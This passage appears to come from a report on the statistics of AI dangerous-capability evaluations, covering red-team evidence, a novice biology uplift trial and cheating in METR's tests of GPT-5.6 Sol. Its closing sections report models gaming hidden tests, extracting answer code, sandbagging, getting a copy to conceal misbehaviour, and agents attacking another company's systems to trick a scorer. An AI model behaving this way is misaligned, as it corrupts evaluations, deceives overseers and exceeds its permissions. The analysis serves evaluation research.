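Evaluators can't get the same saving by recalculating the ordinary upper bound after each run and stopping as soon as it falls below the threshold. If a model's true rate is exactly 10%, which counts as reaching the threshold, evaluators who check the bound once, after 29 runs, will wrongly clear the model 4.7% of the time. If they check after every run, their chance of having cleared it rises to 7.2% by run 46 and 10.3% by run 76. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary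 significance test is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

"Anytime-valid" methods solve this by treating a test as a series of bets. An evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the model reaches the threshold, at odds that would give no expected profit if the hypothesis were true. The chance of ever reaching 20 units would then be at most 5%, so the evaluator can check the total after every run and reject the hypothesis if the total reaches 20.

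### Testing many capabilities at once

Developers test for many dangers, and each test can wrongly clear the model. If a model were exactly at the threshold for ten unrelated capabilities, at least one of ten tests, each with a 5% error rate, would wrongly clear it 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten capabilities and a threshold of a 10% success rate, evaluators would need 51 failures in a row for each capability instead of 29. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction and a less strict one named after Simes.

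By contrast, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends lenient corrections because strict ones such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to tests with opposite starting assumptions. A strict correction makes danger harder to establish in experiments that assume AI gives no dangerous help, whereas it makes a model harder to clear in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's approach, which assumes the capability is present. Evaluators have to check which mistake a correction makes less likely before adopting either recommendation.

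A developer that claims only that its model is below *all* ten thresholds doesn't need the correction. If the model reaches even one of them, that capability's own test would wrongly clear it at most 5% of the time.

### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

An upper bound shows which rates are compatible with the results. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead calculates how far a result should shift someone's belief. The paper is about red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, so Kaur counts harmful responses rather than completed tasks, but the mathematics is the same.

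Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under "elevated risk", the model responds harmfully to a share *p* of the prompts. Under "acceptable risk", it does so at some fraction *r* of that rate, usually half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result, meaning no harmful responses in *n* prompts, is the probability of that result under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk:

Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]^*n*

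To update their belief, people multiply the ratio Λ by the odds they gave to elevated risk before the test. If Λ is near 1, they have learned almost nothing from the test.

Kaur's main example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, so a clean result lowers a 50% chance of elevated risk only to 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result lowers the same 50% chance to about 7%. The table converts more of her results for 520 prompts into changes in the odds.

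| Harm rate under elevated risk | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Effect of a clean result on the odds of elevated risk | Effect of exactly one harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Divides them by 13.7 | Divides them by 6.8 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | Divides them by 1.3 | Multiplies them by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | Divides them by 1.03 | Multiplies them by 1.95 |

Rearranging the formula gives the number of prompts that evaluators need before a clean result can reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were:

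*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)], or roughly −ln τ / [*p*(1 − *r*)]

With *r* at one half, reducing the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, but 46,049 if it is 0.01%. Kaur derives τ from how harmful each kind of error would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds. It should require a hundredfold reduction, which takes 915 prompts at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

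If evaluators can afford at most *N* independent prompts, the formula also gives the harm rate below which a clean result can never be strong enough:

*p*_min ≈ −ln τ / [*N*(1 − *r*)]

If a test uses 100,000 prompts and only has to halve the odds, this minimum is about 0.0014%, or one harmful response in 72,000. Kaur argues that below that rate, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and look for another kind of evidence. She doesn't claim that any particular biological or chemical danger is that rare, because the rates are largely unmeasured. A more sensitive way of detecting harm could make a category testable again, since it would raise the rate that the test measures.

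Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one failure when harm is common. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong at a harm rate of 0.133%. At 1%, the clean result is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because an unsafe model that responds harmfully 1% of the time should produce about five harmful responses in 520 prompts. A model that produces just one is probably safer than feared, so a single failure counts in its favor, as a clean result does. As Kaur acknowledges, a single failure counts against the model only if the assumed rate for an unsafe model is below about 0.27%. That rate must be between 0.13% and 0.27% for a failure to count against the model and a clean result to outweigh it.

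Her comparison also applies only to how *often* harm occurs. Many capability thresholds are closer to the question of whether a model can produce a dangerous output at all. For that question, one reproduced example is nearly conclusive, while a clean result provides almost no evidence.

Kaur's survey of eight public test suites offers some independent support for the criticism that published tests are underpowered. None had an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would take about 3,700 prompts for each model compared. The calculation uses assumed rates, though, and two of the suites don't measure harmful responses.

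### Whether the test would notice a dangerous model

A clean result is stronger evidence of safety if the test would probably have detected a dangerous model. In Kaur's general version of the formula, *q*₁ is the chance that a testing procedure produces harm from a dangerous model, and *q*₀ is the chance for a safe one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]^*n*.

Suppose a team of expert attackers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Now suppose a dangerous model responds harmfully to 0.1% of a benchmark's prompts, and a safe model to 0.05%. It would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to lower the odds by the same factor.

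Now suppose another team also succeeds against 90% of dangerous models, but against 85% of safe ones. Five failed campaigns by this team divide the odds that a model is dangerous by only 7.6, less than one failed campaign by the first team does. If the team succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failures would give no evidence about which kind it had tested. Red teams commonly report the attack success rate, which is 90% in all three cases. These rates are Kaur's illustrations and don't describe real teams.

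In an adaptive attack, each whole campaign counts as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last answer, has carried out one trial. Counting the prompts as a hundred trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence from a failed campaign.

To estimate *q*₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the capability. METR's password-locked model can serve as one, because its makers know what it can do when unlocked. The Astra models play a similar role on Zero Energy. Their successes show that the range can be solved, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures better evidence of a real gap in ability, although a harness that suits Astra may not suit Sol. A control is also less informative if the model under test recognizes the evaluation and holds back, because *q*₁ will then be lower for that model than for the control.

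Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, apply sensitivity to a whole suite of tests. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and assign a detection rate to each part of the scale. They estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test has demonstrated. If a model has crossed the threshold, the chance that the suite misses it is *e*^(−*A*), where *A* is the detection rate added up between the threshold and the model's true level.

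Bova and colleagues give an example in which the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. If a modest detection rate applies along the whole scale, the chance of missing the crossing altogether is just under 0.1. That chance rises to 0.4 if testing becomes sparse above level 6, and exceeds 0.8 if the threshold also lies in the sparsely tested part. They chose the numbers for illustration and assumed that tests never give false alarms.

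Even so, in the model, evaluators may have many tests for abilities that AI systems already show and few for abilities just above the threshold, so a null result there could reflect only a shortage of tests. To avoid this, evaluators have to build the harder tests before they are likely to need them.

### Repeated runs and unrepresentative tasks

The bounds assume independent trials. Suppose a model attempts 30 tasks ten times each and always fails. If the 300 attempts were independent, the upper bound on its success rate would be 1%. But some tasks may be easy for the model and others impossible, so that its ten attempts at any one task tend to have the same result. If they always do, the evaluators have only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of such tasks that the model can do is 9.5%.

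When runs of the same task are partly correlated, statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how strongly those runs resemble one another. With ten runs per task and ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 runs provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and recommends modeling the dependence directly. Evaluators can't estimate ρ from a test with no successes, because every run came out the same. They have to take it from other models' results or assume a high value.

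Repeating one task many times is still a good way to estimate how often a model succeeds at that task. A model that fails all 299 attempts probably succeeds less than 1% of the time, but it might succeed at a slightly different task on the first attempt.

A second assumption is that the test tasks represent the real danger. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly. Evaluators can predict a similar score on other questions from the same set, but real tasks don't come from a standard set, and real conditions may allow much better performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an example from biology, where a multiple-choice test on synthesizing a pathogen may have to stand in for an amateur's attempt to build a bioweapon.

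Kaur shows that a clean result on one distribution of prompts, however many runs it covers, puts no upper limit on the harm rate under another distribution unless evaluators assume some link between the two. The harm could be concentrated in prompts that users send all the time but the test hardly ever includes. She found that prompts from AdvBench and another public benchmark were about three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user requests. Because those requests came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

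Some theoretical work tries to state the necessary link exactly. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski) studies when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks in several environments. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the chance that the next output contains a *kind* of failure testers have not yet seen. The bound is anytime-valid, so a developer can keep testing until it is low enough. The basic method requires test inputs drawn at random from real use, and an extension allows a different source if the developer can account for the difference. Neither condition is easy to meet for misuse, because attackers choose their inputs deliberately and developers don't know in advance what they will choose.

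### Why more runs don't fix weak elicitation

A measured success rate applies to a model with the particular prompts, tools, budget and safety filters used in the test. If a model refuses every request, evaluators can record 10,000 failures and calculate an upper bound of 0.03% on its success rate. This bound is correct for the model that refuses, but it gives no information about a version trained not to refuse.

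More runs can make a wrong verdict more likely when a weakly elicited model sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time with a poor scaffold and 71% with a good one, like GPT-4 Turbo's scores before and after Naptime, and the danger threshold is 10%. Evaluators using the poor scaffold would wrongly rule the capability out 13% of the time with 40 runs, 54% with 89 runs, and about 98% with 400. They would learn more by spending the money for extra runs on a better scaffold.

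METR's rule on rerunning tasks is therefore safe only after good elicitation. The same is true of sequential tests and anytime-valid bounds, which keep luck from misleading evaluators but don't correct for a poor harness.

Zhou and colleagues show something similar in simulations of tests that search for weaknesses in AI systems. They planted a weakness in a simulated model's answers to chemistry questions and compared ways of choosing which questions to check. Methods that fixed their choices in advance often missed the weakness and passed the system. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could find it in 15 to 25 observations. They say that a pass from a weak auditor is mathematically correct, because the system did pass that audit, but that people may mistake it for proof that the system is robust. They show that passing implies general robustness only if the auditor's search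 would eventually find any weakness that exists.

No one has shown that current elicitation methods have this property for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can instead leave a safety buffer, which *Safety Cases* (2024) argues must be large. GPT-2 is so weak that a catastrophe seems unlikely even with better tools, but a model that scores just below the threshold has no such buffer. AISI likewise wants claims that a model lacks a capability to include evidence that the model was not under-elicited or sandbagging, and holds that confidence in these claims should fall as the model's results approach the threshold.

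## The laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology

The bounds in the previous section apply to a model that attempts a task by itself. In biology, developers often worry instead about how much a model would help a person with little training. To measure this, researchers run an uplift trial, which compares people who have AI help with people who don't. A null result in such a trial is as easy to misread as a row of failed runs, because it means only that the researchers did not detect a difference between the groups.

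*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 participants, which the paper describes as the largest and longest of its kind in a physical laboratory.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most participants were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They all took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. Both groups could search the web and watch videos. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group.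 Four people in that group later reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks modeled on reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The virus was harmless, and the tasks did not form a single procedure. Staff set the goals but gave no technical instructions, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers decided in advance that the primary outcome would be success at all three middle tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production).

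### Results

Four of the 77 people in the AI group achieved the primary outcome (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the AI group about 76% of the time.

| Outcome | Difference (AI minus internet), percentage points | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
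|---|---|---|
| All three middle tasks | −1.4 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | +4.2 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | +13.6 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly | −2.8 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | +6.3 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | +3.8 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no difference. Cell culture came closest to a significant result, with success rates of 68.8% in the AI group and 55.3% in the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The researchers did not correct for testing four tasks as secondary outcomes. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125, which the second result does not meet. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on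 average.

Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also looked at partial progress. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are correlated, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounts for this estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

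The researchers also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from weak assumptions about plausible effects and updates them with the data. It estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gave an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. This estimate uses more of the data than the primary comparison, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results, and it depends on the assumption that the five tasks have something in common.

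### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

The trial's significance test assumed that AI makes no difference, and the results did not reject that assumption. This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because the trial had nine successes in total and could easily have missed a real effect. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead.

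When planning the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to achieve the primary outcome. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed about the trial predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions imply that AI would slightly more than double the success rate. Both groups did much worse than predicted, but the interval of 0.24 to 2.62 includes a doubling, so the results don't rule out the predicted effect of AI.

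Hong and colleagues call their trial underpowered. They calculated afterwards that it would have had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

### Equivalence testing

A trial can support a claim of "no uplift that matters" only if somebody has defined what matters. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence testing, in which researchers decide on the smallest effect that would concern them before collecting data. If the whole confidence interval lies inside that limit after the trial, they can conclude that any effect is too small to matter. Otherwise they can't, however large the p-value is.

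The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one for a harmful effect and one for a beneficial effect. For a dangerous capability, only the upper limit matters, because a model that makes novices worse at building viruses is not a safety problem.

The framework measures uplift as the ratio *U* of performance with AI to performance without it, and gives *U* ≥ 5 as an example of an effect large enough to cause concern. Hong and colleagues did not set such a limit because they designed their trial to detect a benefit. The table shows what their primary result would imply under four possible limits.

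| Smallest ratio that matters | AI group's success rate at that ratio, if the internet group's is 6.6% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | Ruled out |
| 3 | 20% | Ruled out |
| 2 | 13% | Inconclusive |
| 1.5 | 10% | Inconclusive |

These verdicts are the same whether we use the upper end of the published two-sided interval, 2.62, or a one-sided 95% upper bound, about 2.2. If the limit were 2.5, the verdict would depend on which bound is used.

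The trial therefore rules out a very large uplift for these novices and models on this workflow, but is inconclusive about a doubling. A developer asking whether its model "meaningfully" helps novices would get "no" with a limit of 5 and "inconclusive" with a limit of 2, so it has to choose the limit before seeing the data. A limit of 5 also seems too lenient for a danger this severe, since it would treat a fourfold increase in the number of capable novices as too small to matter.

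Researchers also need to decide in advance whether to measure a ratio or a difference. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. This excludes the 21.6-point gain that the researchers had planned for, but the interval for the ratio includes the corresponding doubling. The difference is the number of additional novices who would succeed out of every hundred who try, which is arguably closer to the risk, but it depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. The ratio is less reliable when hardly anyone succeeds without AI, because if nobody in the internet group succeeds, a single success in the AI group makes it infinite. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny, but in a small trial it could also be due to luck.

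### Power and preregistration

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Vaccaro and her co-authors argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that uplift trials should reverse the usual priorities of behavioral science, because overlooking a model that helps an attacker cause a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm. They want a 5% false-alarm rate and at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, so that a trial would miss such an effect no more than 5% of the time.

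Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that nearly a fifth of the internet group would succeed. Raising the power to 95% takes only about a quarter more participants under that assumption, but it would not have solved their problem, because fewer people succeeded than they assumed. At the rate they observed, a trial would need roughly 640 people in each group, more than eight times as many as they had, to have a 95% chance of ruling out a doubling, even if AI made no difference. It may be cheaper to choose tasks that more people can finish, or to give them more time. The researchers suggest larger pilot studies and longer trials.

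Preregistration means recording the planned outcome measures and analysis before the results are known. In their framework, Vaccaro and her co-authors argue for it because uplift trials can influence whether a company releases a model, which may tempt people to choose the analysis that gives a convenient answer. Because the plans may contain dangerous details, the researchers propose that government AI safety institutes run a secure registry with restricted access, where independent reviewers check the methods before data collection begins.

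The Hong trial shows that preregistration can be useful even when plans have to change. The researchers registered the trial before it started and a detailed analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. Between the two registrations, they replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. After the laboratory work had ended, they also lowered the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level, to match what their own staff could achieve. Readers can see this change, and the researchers could not have known which group it would favor, so it is less suspicious than such a late change would normally be.

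### Keeping graders from knowing who had AI

A grader who knows which participants had AI help may unintentionally score borderline work according to what they expect. Blinded grading prevents this by hiding which group each participant was in. The people who designed the trial can also grade it blind, although using separate graders provides further protection.

In the Hong trial, participants labeled their samples with a secret code. Two couriers who knew the groups collected the samples but took no part in designing the trial, assessing the outcomes or analyzing the data. Samples from both groups were in the same batches, so staff could not guess the group from the time of delivery. Participants unavoidably knew their own group. Disagreements between graders were unlikely to matter much, because success depended on numerical criteria such as the share of living cells or an exact match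 to a DNA sequence. Deciding who had attended enough to count as having completed the trial did require judgment, and an independent committee of three, also blinded, made that decision.

In two earlier studies, both from January 2024, graders had to score written work instead. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and a point-by-point scoring guide. An expert from the firm scored the answers without knowing which participants had used the model, a second outside expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. The write-up gives no rule for settling disagreements between the experts.

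Hiding participants' groups from graders was also harder with written answers. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 tended to write longer, more detailed answers, which could have given graders a clue. Longer answers might also score higher for completeness because people using only the internet don't write down everything they find. Grading laboratory work has an advantage here because cells and DNA samples don't reveal a participant's writing style.

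The other study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), came from RAND, an American think tank. It compared 12 teams of three people who spent up to seven weeks planning a fictional biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale.

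Mouton and colleagues handled disagreements with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts score separately, discuss their reasons and then score again. At a two-day meeting, the expert who had given a plan the lowest score spoke first, then the one who had given the highest, and then the rest. Everyone then submitted a final score without having to agree. This process lowered scores by more than half a point on average, more than twice the 0.22-point difference between teams with and without AI. That doesn't bias the comparison if the discussion affects both groups equally, but it shows how imprecise the measurement was.

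### How the researchers worded their null results

In the OpenAI study, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" and called the finding too small to be conclusive. OpenAI was right that the finding was inconclusive, but the study doesn't support the upper bound implied by "at most" because, as OpenAI acknowledged, it could detect only very large effects with 100 participants.

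According to a footnote, the difference in accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy, without correcting for multiple comparisons. The same data could therefore have led to a headline about AI uplift. OpenAI warned that standard statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, but false negatives may do much more harm when the question is whether a model is dangerous.

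RAND's teams with AI scored slightly worse than those with only the internet (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues accurately reported "no statistically significant difference" in the viability of the plans. Their published scores imply a 95% interval for the effect of AI from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, on a scale where the internet-only teams averaged 3.5. They also concluded that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond" what the models could help with, but twelve teams are too few to establish that.

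The researchers acknowledged that the participants' lack of expertise or the study's design could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the teams using it went back to searching the web. METR would class such refusals as spurious failures.

Summaries can remove the remaining caution. RAND's abstract states that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, but the title of a forum post about the study drops the qualifier "measurably" and begins *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that neither the RAND nor the OpenAI findings should be considered conclusive.

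Hong and colleagues wrote that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" how often novices completed complex laboratory procedures but "were associated with a modest performance benefit". This is more careful than claiming no effect, since it reports the signs of uplift alongside the null result. The first part is right if "substantially" means a fivefold increase, but unproven if it means a doubling.

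### What the trial says about later models

The trial's upper bound applies to the models participants used, mostly Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's models from before GPT-5. GPT-5 became available only in the last two weeks or so of the trial. A more capable later model could provide uplift above the bound. A positive result would have stayed valid for longer, because a later model that is at least as capable and as easy to use should help novices at least as much.

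Some evidence suggests that uplift has grown on written tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists company results, including Anthropic's ratios for a task about reconstructing a virus, which rose from 1.32 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5. The list gives no sample sizes for these figures, so the trend may be partly noise.

Results on written tasks can also differ greatly from results in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI help raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI help (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is consistent with the laboratory trial, since novices may get much better answers from a model and still fail to keep cells alive. Participants in both groups of the Hong trial named YouTube as their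 most helpful resource, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

Novices may also have failed to use the models effectively. Participants in an uplift trial do much of the elicitation, and those in this trial had only four hours of training. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. On the DNA task, models often gave participants wrong sequences and materials, and a novice would struggle to notice these errors. Yet people who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. A determined attacker could spend months learning to use the models well, or have tools that make this learning unnecessary. Hong and colleagues therefore advise against using their results to estimate the worst case.

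The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and its materials, simplified the DNA task, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. Even a large uplift would therefore not have proved that a novice with AI could make a dangerous virus. A developer could try to argue that its model is safe because of the obstacles the trial left out, but it would need separate evidence that the model doesn't help people overcome them.

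## Cheating and deliberate underperformance: the evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5

In the laboratory trial, participants could not influence how staff graded their work, because a DNA sequence either matched the target or didn't. An AI model that works on a computer may be able to cheat by finding the answers or the grading code there, which makes its score too high. It may also recognize a test and deliberately underperform, known as sandbagging, which makes its score too low. In 2026, cheating made METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost unusable, and the possibility of sandbagging complicated a test of GPT-5.5.

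### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a human needs to do the task, regardless of how long the model takes.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the staff run a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then fit a curve for the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

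ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β(ln *H* − ln *t*)

Here *H* is the horizon, because *p* is 50% when *t* equals *H*, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR checks for cheating before it fits the curve. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and decide which to rescore. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear examples of cheating on its tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) changed or removed some tasks, in part because they were easy to cheat on. It also increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. That is still not many, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

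### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released to the public. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids as cheating. On one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

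The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None published |

Counting the runs as failures probably makes the estimate too low. A model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly, but it gets the same score as a model that tried and failed. Undetected cheating has the opposite effect, because those runs count as successes.

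If the runs in which Sol cheated count as successes, the estimate is too high, because Sol gets credit for software work it didn't do. Some of the cheating may have required skill at finding flaws in computer systems, but the tasks weren't designed to measure that skill.

Dropping the runs in which Sol cheated would be neutral only if it cheated at random. In a broader review, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. If Sol cheated mainly when it would otherwise have failed, dropping those runs removes mostly failures and makes the estimate too high. Dropping them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

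A simplified example shows why the horizon changes so much. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks. On sixteen-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, fails honestly in 30% and cheats in 30%. If evaluators count cheating as failure, the success rate on the long tasks is 40% and the curve gives a horizon of about 10 hours. Dropping the cheating runs raises the success rate to 57% and the horizon to 24 hours, and counting them as successes raises these to 70% and 91 hours. The last horizon is almost nine times the first because the curve no longer falls to 50% within the range of the tasks, so evaluators have to extend it far beyond the longest task they ran.

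If reviewers had found every case of cheating, Sol's honest success rate would lie between the rates that produced the lowest and highest estimates. But a range from 11 hours to more than 270 is too wide to be useful. The 11.3-hour estimate is the only one below METR's 16-hour limit, and its interval extends well past that limit. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

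Evaluators could close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, much as they do after a crash or a refusal under METR's 2024 protocol. METR thinks the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task also affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might help. However, evaluators would first have to find each loophole, and the model may find another on the next attempt.

METR's standard method also makes a model that frequently cheats look weaker than an equally capable model that doesn't. This convention is acceptable for a public chart of AI progress, but in a safety evaluation, underestimating a model's ability is the more dangerous error. The 2024 protocol took the opposite approach by making suspicious successes hard to exclude. Publishing all three estimates for Sol avoids relying on either convention.

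### The smaller correction for GPT-5.4

Cheating was much easier to correct for with GPT-5.4, which METR had added to its chart in April 2026. At first the model's successes implied a horizon of about 13 hours. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that human reviewers then found that some of these successes came from cheating, and that removing their effect lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

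The treatment of cheating changed GPT-5.4's estimate by a factor of about two and Sol's by at least 24. Both of GPT-5.4's figures are also within the range METR's tasks can measure. Even so, halving a horizon could easily reverse a verdict near a threshold, and here the halving depended on a few people's decisions about which successes were legitimate.

OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which apparent successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions. In its post on Sol, METR shows the effect of those decisions well and gives examples of the cheating, but it doesn't report how many runs it classed as cheating. Readers therefore can't tell whether the difference between 11 and 270 hours comes from a few runs or many.

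### Ruling out the Critical level by other means

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together these suggested that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

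In November 2025, METR could use its own measurement to support its judgment that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk incremental improvement, because the interval for that model's time horizon ended below six hours. For Sol, even the interval around the lowest estimate extends to 40 hours. The time-horizon test was therefore inconclusive, and METR compared Sol with other models to rule out that it had reached the threshold.

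METR's conclusion is plausible. The Critical threshold is very high, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But both of METR's reasons have weaknesses. The benchmark scores came from the developer, and a model that cheats on METR's tasks may also cheat on other tests. The trend is a good guide to the typical new model, but evaluators test each model partly to find out whether it departs from the trend. This evidence would not have been enough for a lower threshold, or for a model closer to the Critical one.

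METR also finds some reassurance in the cheating itself, in a post that OpenAI had the right to review before publication. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI detected incidents during internal use and told METR about them. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It would be more worried if later models seemed to behave much better, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. This concern is based partly on the incidents OpenAI reported, which included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

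### Keeping the scorer out of the model's reach

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

A scorer therefore has to be out of the model's reach even if the model escapes its test environment. Forbidding cheating is not enough, since METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task had already ruled out. Evaluators should keep hidden tests and reference answers off the model's machine and off any network it could get into. After a run ends, they can copy the finished work to a separate system and score it there. Logs need the same protection, because reviewers depend on them to tell whether a success was legitimate.

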